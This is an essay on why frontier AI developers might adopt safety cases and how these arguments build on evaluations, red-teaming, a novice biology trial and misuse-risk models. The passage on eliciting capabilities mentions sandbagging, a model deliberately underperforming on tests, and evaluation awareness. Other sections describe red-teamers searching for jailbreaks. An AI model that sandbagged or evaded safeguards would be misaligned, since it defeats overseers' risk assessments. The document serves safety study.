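# Why frontier AI developers might adopt safety cases, and what they add to evaluations

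## What safety cases and evaluations are

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for systems such as nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Since 2024, researchers, government bodies and some companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers already test these models before release. These tests, called evaluations, supply much of the evidence in a safety case for an AI model. People disagree about how much the argument adds to the evaluations, and whether anyone should rely on it.

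### Origin in other industries

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant checking that a product had the features prescribed by design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s prompted the move away from this approach. Critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

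In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators make a safety case for each offshore installation, and British regulations of 1992 required them to submit one to the regulator. The method has since spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. It has also drawn severe criticism, particularly after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

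Traditional safety cases fit AI models awkwardly. An aircraft control system follows a precise specification and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and engineers can use established techniques to list the ways it can fail. AI developers, by contrast, train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give this difference as a main reason why traditional safety cases do not carry over unchanged. Developers learn much of what a model can do through evaluations.

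### Evaluations

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well a safeguard works.

A capability test measures what a model can do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes one for cyberattacks. Testers give the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which it must find and exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text, and compare its score with a cybersecurity apprentice's. A score no higher than the apprentice's is evidence that the model could not raise a technical non-expert to the apprentice's level.

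A behaviour test measures what a model does when it has a choice. For example, testers might give the model a job as an office assistant in a simulated company, let it come across signs of fraud, and then have a simulated auditor question it. The score is the share of runs in which the model lies. A low score is not evidence that the model cannot lie, because it may be able to lie but rarely do so.

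A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, limiting access or monitoring use. Developers test safeguards mainly by red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make them fail. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who says that the AI company Anthropic's safeguards against misuse held up under thousands of hours of red-teaming by fairly skilled contractors. Clymer infers only that jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, are hard to find, and he adds that bad actors might buy them.

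### The four components of a safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works from a Ministry of Defence definition, which requires a safety case to make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Buhl and colleagues break a similar definition into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. It specifies the model, its safeguards and the deployment context, meaning who can use the model, through what access and with which tools. The developer also states which later changes the case covers and which require a new one, and may set a time limit, such as two years. As Goemans and colleagues point out, a developer cannot effectively withdraw a model once anyone can download and copy it, so the case for such a release needs more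 foresight than the case for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Objectives are the requirements that define "safe enough". Many industries use risk thresholds to divide risk into three regions: unacceptable, acceptable, and a middle region where the operator must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. An objective can also be comparative, as when the maker of a self-driving car commits to showing that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Both kinds of objective concern outcomes, so a developer can cite its use of a design standard or the best available testing techniques as evidence, but not as the safety case's conclusion.

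Arguments connect the evidence to the objective. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and continues until each claim is specific enough to check. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two methods, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one claim for each way an attacker might use the model. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with one that can be tested, so that "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of exercises". Decomposition assumes that the list of parts is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. The developer has to write down and defend these assumptions. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim.

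Evaluation results are the most familiar kind of evidence in a safety case, but a developer may also cite mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement, or documents such as an incident response plan. A reviewer has to check both whether each piece of evidence is sound and whether it is relevant to the claim it is meant to support.

Authors often draw the structure as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Boxes for goals, strategies, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications form a kind of flow chart that runs from the top claim down to the evidence.

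### A worked sketch

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four components with an imaginary model. The scope specifies that the model has 1 trillion parameters and that its developer trained it on web text with 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, then fine-tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. It also specifies that anyone with a free online account can use the model through the developer's servers, and that an AI assistant monitors activity and passes suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.

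The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that context. Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths:

P(event with ≥ 1,000 deaths) < 10<sup>−7</sup> per year

An inability argument supports the objective: the model is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues divide that claim into a series of capability "red lines", levels of dangerous ability that the model must not cross, and offer evidence that it crosses none of them.

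*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard steps of such an argument in more detail. A red team works out strategies that users, or the model itself, could use to cause an unacceptable outcome if there were no restrictions. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model to succeed at the tasks, for instance on human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do (a process called elicitation), that the model will remain incapable throughout the deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real users at thinking up strategies.

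With these steps in view, the red-line argument comes down to four claims, and the evidence in the sketch matches them as follows.

| Claim beneath the objective | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause a catastrophe | A risk identification report, with its method, a classification of risks and external verification |
| A model below every red line could not cause harm on that scale | The results of a consultation of experts, with their names and the method |
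| The model is below every red line now | An evaluation report with the method, the results and the test script; a report by external red-teamers |
| The model will stay below them while the case is in force | An analysis of trends that forecasts how far later enhancements will raise its capabilities |

The last claim needs its own evidence because a model can gain abilities after release. Users find better prompts, and programmers build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The sketch therefore includes two margins above the model's measured capabilities. One covers the improvement expected from a year of progress in prompting and scaffolding. The other covers the improvement from further training that uses more than 10 per cent of the original training's computing power. Once the model's gains exceed these margins, the developer has to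 prepare a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case with this structure or content would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Its weakest part is probably the figure of 1 in 10 million for the yearly probability of mass death. A capability test produces a score, which is not itself a probability. The figure affects the argument only through where the red lines are set, and the sketch relies on expert judgement to set them.

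A month later, Goemans and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the sketch, chose a qualitative objective for their cyber template. They think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test results to such a threshold would suggest a level of rigour that isn't yet possible. They accept that their objective, "no unacceptable cyber risk", leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Buhl and colleagues had expected safety cases to start with broad qualitative objectives and move towards direct measures of risk as methods improved.

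### The burden of proof and the decision

A developer making a safety case must start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and then overturn it. Suppose evaluators cannot tell whether a model is below one of the red lines, because the exercises were too easy or the testers ran out of time. The developer would still release the model under a policy of stopping only when a test reveals danger. If a safety case were required, the claim that the model is below the red line would have no support, so the argument would fail and the model would count as unsafe until someone repaired the argument.

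*Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, compares two aircraft manufacturers. One reports 100 test flights without a crash. The other goes through every known way the aircraft could fail and gives evidence that each will not happen or that a safeguard will contain it. The introduction assumes most passengers would prefer to fly with the second manufacturer. One reader disagreed in a reply, arguing that people who believe they have thought of everything often turn out to be wrong, and asked for test flights in bad weather and through flocks of birds as well. The objection is fair, though a good safety case would include those flights as evidence.

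In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people responsible for the decision then receive it. Within a company, these roles could be filled by a dedicated writing team, a separate review team and senior management. In some regulated industries, the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues assign the review to a red team. Both the red team and the decision-maker can reject the case and send it back with comments.

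In established practice, engineers begin the case while they design the system and repeat the three steps to keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that most work on AI safety cases neglects this and concentrates on release, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are one step among many. The criticism applies to the sketch above, since none of its five pieces of evidence concerns a choice made during development. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues' recommendation that developers outline the case when they plan a training run and revise it after release, at intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak. For example, if the case assumes that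 the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, they want the developer to track the share it actually refuses in use.

### Frameworks, system cards and lists of results

A safety case concerns one model in one deployment context, whereas a safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all of a developer's frontier models. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. A developer may base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the model is below every threshold or that the promised safeguards are in place. According to Buhl and colleagues, however, complying with the framework is not enough, and the developer must also justify the framework and explain why a model below its thresholds is safe enough to release in the way proposed.

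A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it and report its test results. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments, because readers see low scores on dangerous tasks and infer that the model is safe to release. They suggest that developers could begin with safety cases that only make this inference explicit.

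A list of test results leaves even more for the reader to judge. It would report only that the model scores no higher than an apprentice on the capture-the-flag exercises. In a safety case, the developer would also have to defend the claims that the exercises are a good proxy for attacks on real infrastructure, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that an attacker has no easier route to the same harm.

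## The case that test results alone cannot show a model is safe enough

Advocates of safety cases accept that developers learn a good deal about a model from evaluations. But they argue that "safe enough" is a judgement about what will happen when people use the model, so someone has to explain why its behaviour in tests supports that judgement. Buhl and colleagues therefore require the argument in a safety case to explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Test results supply only the evidence, which is one of the four components of a safety case.

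According to AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, published in November 2024, people arguably make an implicit inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Low scores in a system card arguably imply such an argument too. AISI expects that writing the argument down will make it easier to find exactly where people disagree and to see how the argument might fail for future systems. Buhl and colleagues add that risk assessment for frontier AI is still new and therefore likely to contain errors, so it is more useful to let a reviewer examine the reasoning.

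The more capable a model is, the more explanation its test scores need. In August 2024, AISI held that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. If a model fails even the simplest version of a dangerous task, a modest error in the test would not change the conclusion. AISI thinks confidence in an argument that a model lacks an ability should fall as the model's scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters much more whether the test reflects real ability and whether the threshold is set correctly.

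### Covering the ways harm could come about

Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template to make each step of an inability argument explicit. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In a full safety case, this claim would be one branch alongside others for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer would also have to show that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

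The risk models sit below the top claim and describe how an attack might happen. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Their technical non-expert might be a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to spare. The next tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice, has one to three years of professional experience. The AI model provides "uplift" if it lets someone in one tier perform like someone in a higher tier.

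No developer can test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot help with these, they reason, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. This saves a great deal of testing, but the inference is unreliable if a model can fail tasks that people find easy and pass ones that people find hard. Goemans and colleagues also raise the objection that governments keep some attack methods secret for national security, so a developer may not know that they exist. They suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

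Tests cannot cover a kind of attack that nobody has yet imagined. The template therefore separates conventional attacks from novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer promises to monitor for them, to revise the safety case if they appear, and to follow an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could occur faster than the monitors can respond, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. No evaluation score supports the half of the cyber claim that covers novel attacks, which depends entirely on the company's future conduct.

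### Choosing the tasks and the threshold

For conventional attacks, the template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer has to show that success in these exercises predicts success in a real attack, either by demonstrating that the steps are similar or by confirming the link with experiments or experts.

Testers also need something to compare the score with. If the threshold is an apprentice's performance, they have to know how apprentices and non-experts score on the same exercises with only internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues regard experiments with real people as the ideal way to find out, but concede that volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation and may not face the same practical constraints. They also list two reasons to doubt the whole procedure. Evaluators under commercial pressure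 to release a model may choose tasks that it does badly on, and separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses may not reflect what the model can do when it combines the two.

Even an accurate comparison would not explain why danger becomes unacceptable at an apprentice's level of skill. Goemans and colleagues do not try to settle how much risk is acceptable, which depends partly on the model's benefits. They assume that someone outside the safety case has already weighed those benefits. A developer using the template would therefore have to take the most important element, the limit on acceptable risk, from elsewhere, whether it is stated in numbers or in words.

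Testers must also choose a setting. They can let the model attempt the exercises by itself, let it work with hints from a human overseer, or have people attempt the exercises with the model's help. Results may differ between these settings. Goemans and colleagues note that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent, a program that lets the model act with tools over many steps, and that the agent might outperform the same attacker chatting with the model.

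Results in virology illustrate how much the setting can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with help from language models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. Different model versions may explain part of the gap between the novices and the models. The novices also probably did not get, or did not recognise, the best answers their models could give. A developer concerned about novices would look first at the 28 per cent, while one concerned about automated agents or skilled users would look at the higher figures.

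### Drawing out what the model can do

A low score supports an inability argument only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues divide failures to do this into two kinds. Testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

How much effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on the attacker they are considering. For an unskilled attacker, a limited attempt may be enough, because that person would not get much more out of the model. For the most capable attackers, testers would have to refine prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it on examples of the task until further work brought little improvement. An independent reviewer would then examine the documentation and transcripts.

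Goemans and colleagues give several reasons why this might still fall short:

- Some people who discover better techniques keep them private, so testers may not know about the best ones.
- A state may have better material for fine-tuning than the developer, such as its own unpublished database of vulnerabilities.
- Fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability if the examples do not suit the way the model would solve the problem.
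- A model able to resist fine-tuning might emerge if capabilities jumped suddenly from one generation to the next.

For the first two problems, they mainly recommend setting the threshold low enough that some hidden ability would not matter. They considered sandbagging very unlikely in 2024 models, though the related problem of evaluation awareness has since become more pressing.

The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work assign probabilities instead. This would matter because small doubts about several claims add up. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident about each of five claims: that the risk models are complete, the tasks are relevant, the threshold is right, elicitation was adequate and the result will last. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only about 77 per cent confident that all five are true, since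 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.77. A developer that writes out the argument may therefore be less confident than one that looks only at the test score.

Some claims in the template have no supporting evidence. Goemans and colleagues assume, for example, that the only important reasons testers might underestimate a model are their own lack of effort and sandbagging by the model. Stating this assumption gives reviewers a specific claim to question, though it doesn't make the claim true.

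### How long the result holds

An inability argument can become invalid if a model gains abilities after release, and it does not apply to a more capable successor. The cyber template dates from 2024, and leading models have since become too capable for such an argument to work.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding bugs that people had missed. AISI tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises and multi-step attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found that it outperformed earlier models but could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. A developer could hardly argue that such a model is no better than an apprentice. Its unreliability against hardened networks might support a narrower claim about well-defended targets. For other targets,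 the developer would need another kind of argument, such as one based on safeguards.

The list of steps is still useful, even though the conclusion no longer fits the leading models. AISI expects that arguments based on safeguards will usually include inability claims, which will need the same support.

### A randomised trial in biology

The most detailed evidence on how test scores relate to real use comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post published by METR, which evaluates AI models. The post is by one of the researchers who then tested whether novices could turn such knowledge into laboratory work.

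*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Everyone worked without scientific guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

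Hong and colleagues' preregistered main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

This result is less informative than the size of the trial suggests, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

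Hong and colleagues pooled results across all five tasks in the trial and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have been a modest hindrance, had no effect or been a considerable benefit. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became apparent, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other measures point in the same direction. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

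The trial bears very differently on different safety claims.

| Safety claim | What the trial contributes |
|---|---|
| Most novices with mid-2025 models cannot complete the core tasks within eight weeks | Direct support: only 4 of 77 did so, with safety classifiers off |
| Mid-2025 models do not make a novice three times as likely to succeed at a typical task | Moderate support: the interval ends at 2.62, but it comes from an analysis chosen afterwards |
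| Mid-2025 models give novices no help | No support: the best estimate is a 1.4-fold improvement |
| Mid-2025 models give little help to people with biological training | No direct evidence: the trial recruited only people with minimal laboratory experience |
| A novice could not use a model to carry out a biological attack | Little support: participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project |
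| Later models, or specialised tools built on them, are equally limited | No direct evidence |

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". One reason for caution is that forty per cent of the participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, so they may have missed some of the help available. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. The study does not establish how much a skilled user could have gained from the same models.

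*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The same review describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based biological tasks. That figure is larger than any in the laboratory trial, but it does not contradict the trial, which measured work with real cells rather than answers. A developer that cited only one of the two studies could overstate or understate how much models help novices.

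The result may also go out of date quickly. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial, and both models were several months old by the time Hong and colleagues published. How quickly the finding dates depends on why the participants failed. If they failed only because laboratory work requires practical skill, improving the written advice would make little difference. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the transcripts by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which found that models often gave incorrect advice. Some of the barrier therefore came from the models' mistakes, which a more accurate model could avoid.

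### What a clean run of tests can rule out

Other safety claims are about how often something goes wrong, such as how often a model complies with a dangerous request. Statistics limits what even the most careful testing can show about these rates.

Let *p* be the true failure rate, and suppose testers run *n* independent trials that are representative of real use. The probability that they see no failures is

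(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a clean run rules out only those failure rates that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound is the value of *p* for which the expression equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

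If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed that often would still pass all 3,000 trials about 5 per cent of the time. A model with a failure rate of 1 in a million would pass them all 99.7 per cent of the time, so the test cannot rule out that rate. To lower the upper bound to 1 in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

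The difference between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in a million matters for a widely used model. Over 10 million comparable requests, the first would produce about 10,000 failures and the second about 10. A perfect score on 3,000 trials gives a developer little evidence about which to expect.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent and representative. If testers run 100 slight variations on each of 30 prompts, the 3,000 results provide much less information than 3,000 independent trials would. Attackers also search for inputs that make a model fail, so finding no failures in a sample of ordinary requests is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could find after a week of trying.

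Trials with people reach the same limit much sooner. If none of the 77 participants given language models had completed the core tasks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate would still have been nearly 4 per cent, or about 1 novice in 26.

Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case aims for a yearly probability of mass death below 1 in 10 million, which looks extremely demanding given this limit. If each year of use counted as one trial, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to support that figure by observation alone. Any developer making such a claim therefore has to reach it by reasoning. It might estimate how often a dangerous request succeeds, how often the person behind it has the means to act, and how often such a person would cause mass deaths, and then multiply the three estimates.

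That reasoning needs its own evidence. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is conditional on the steps before it, or if the steps are independent. Success at one step may well make success at the next more likely, since the people most able to get past a model's refusals may also be the most able to act on what they learn. A written argument lets reviewers check for this dependence, but the sample is still only 3,000. The 3/*n* limit is therefore a reason to require an argument for very low risks, and also to distrust one that reaches such a number with too little evidence.

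### How much a good evaluation report can do

A good evaluation report could contain much of this reasoning without anyone calling it a safety case. Hong and colleagues, for example, describe who took part in their trial, what they left out, how little statistical power they had and which conclusions readers should not draw. These details answer many of the questions a safety case reviewer would ask.

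Evaluators can also decide in advance what a result will mean. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out what a study of uplift must specify: the kind of attacker, what they could do without the model, the scope of the attack, the scoring criteria and the rule for deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, applied this framework to attack plans written by people with minimal technical training. Their baseline is what an attacker could do with public tools such as a search engine, and the attack must be intended to cause at least 100 casualties.

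Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Reporting only the expert ratings would have made the danger look wider than it did in the comparison with public tools. The researchers built several steps of the argument into the evaluation by fixing the baseline and the decision rule beforehand.

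In practice, reports often fall short of this. Gupta and colleagues cite work finding that no model report met the criteria for chemical and biological evaluations in STREAM, a reporting standard. Developers' reports could therefore be better, but this does not show that they need to become safety cases, since a company that leaves important details out of its test reports might leave them out of a safety case too.

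A report can disclose the limits of a test and still draw too strong a conclusion from it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial that compared how much help Reflection's model Beam and another model, Kimi K3, gave a novice in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The report acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work, covered one pathogen, had few participants and produced a significant outlier. It then states that Reflection can "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

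That conclusion does not follow, because a small sample with an outlier may be too noisy to reveal an effect even if there is one. A comparison between two models also cannot establish, by itself, that neither helps more than a search engine. In a safety case, the developer would list this trial as evidence for the claim of "no material uplift", and a reviewer would have to decide whether that evidence was strong enough. A careful reader can notice the same problem in an ordinary report if it gives enough detail.

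Researchers reporting a single trial can state its limits without judging what would happen beyond them. Hong and colleagues, for example, rightly do not extend their findings to trained users or later models. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to go further, because trained users will have access to it and the release may last for years. Someone has to judge whether those untested conditions are safe enough, and a safety case requires the developer to put that judgement in writing and defend it.

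Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument makes it easier to see how new information affects the safety of the whole system. If a later trial found large uplift among biology graduates, for instance, the developer could identify the claims that relied on the model giving graduates little help and reconsider the release. An evaluation report could also state a conclusion about the deployment, support each step of the argument and record what depends on what, but it would then effectively be a safety case.

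## How one argument combines tests, safeguards and conditions of use

Once a model passes a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to cause the relevant harm. To release it anyway, the developer has to make a safeguards argument, which is that the model could cause the harm but its safeguards and conditions of use keep the remaining risk low enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same change in argument.

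No single test measures the remaining risk. Capability tests and red-teaming do not show how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist or how much damage a successful attempt would do. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI therefore asks how developers should measure a safeguard's strength and what threshold would correspond to a given level of risk. It answers with a worked example that it wrote with outside researchers.

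### From red-teaming to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant through its own servers. Tests have shown that the assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, which it might state in deaths or financial losses per year. Safety frameworks often describe risk levels in words, so the developer must first turn one of these levels into a number.

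The case concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Besides refusal training and classifiers, the safeguards include identity checks, account bans, payments to people who report weaknesses, and daily fixes for the weaknesses found.

The developer first estimates how much effort it takes to get past these safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests representing the steps a novice would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent.

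Several details of the test make the estimate conservative. The developer hires red-teamers for their skill, pays them for success and excludes people who hold shares in the company. They may tackle the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker would need answers in a particular order. The developer adds the delay a ban would have caused instead of banning a red-teamer's account. A separate team estimates that delay, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

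The developer combines the curves, extends them beyond the period tested and puts them into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. This calculates the harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened without it:

*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>

*R*<sub>post</sub> is the yearly risk with the protected assistant available, and *R*<sub>none</sub> is the yearly risk with no assistant. Each is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

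*R*<sub>none</sub> = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*<sub>post</sub> = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

(The published formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. This seems to be a misprint.) The red-team results enter through a final equation:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

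Here *r* is the number of harmful requests a novice has made. Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a day, so 300 requests take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk because some novices give up before then.

Most of the inputs are judgements.

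| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | How long people are willing to spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
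| *Q* | Rate at which a novice makes harmful requests | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |
| Threshold | The most added harm that the developer will accept | Policy choice |

The paper leaves these quantities as symbols, and an online version of the model supplies example values. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They list six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning the developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They also warn against being so cautious as to "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

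One of these assumptions is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. The same *a* appears in both risk formulas, so the model leaves out anyone who would try only because the assistant had made success more likely. A developer could allow for this by using a higher *a* when calculating *R*<sub>post</sub>, but it couldn't learn how much higher from a red-team exercise.

The form of *E*(*r*) also matters. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards on almost any request, so most of the effort comes at the start. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is a large improvement, but several hours would hardly delay a project that takes months. Novices would probably need longer than AISI's specialists, unless they could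 copy a jailbreak someone had already shared. If a safeguards argument is to cover a patient novice, account bans and rapid fixes may have to provide most of the delay.

### Monitoring and the month to respond

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer does not release the assistant if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below it, red-teaming continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. When new results suggest that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

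Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating a deployment in which every safeguard suddenly fails. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold, because novices still need time to complete their projects. The one-month figure is an arbitrary stand-in, and the three-month figure depends on the example's parameters. If someone could cause the harm within days, the developer would respond too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

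The safety case then combines all of this under three claims. The first is that helping novices along the chosen route is the only way the assistant could push the risk above the threshold. The second is that, with the safeguards and the response policy in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

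Only part of the supporting evidence is experimental. Expert assessment is the only evidence that the test requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and parameters are cautious enough. The only evidence that the developer will act within a month is its own policy. A reviewer could accept every red-team result and still reject the case because experts had underestimated how long attackers persist.

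### One score, three deployments

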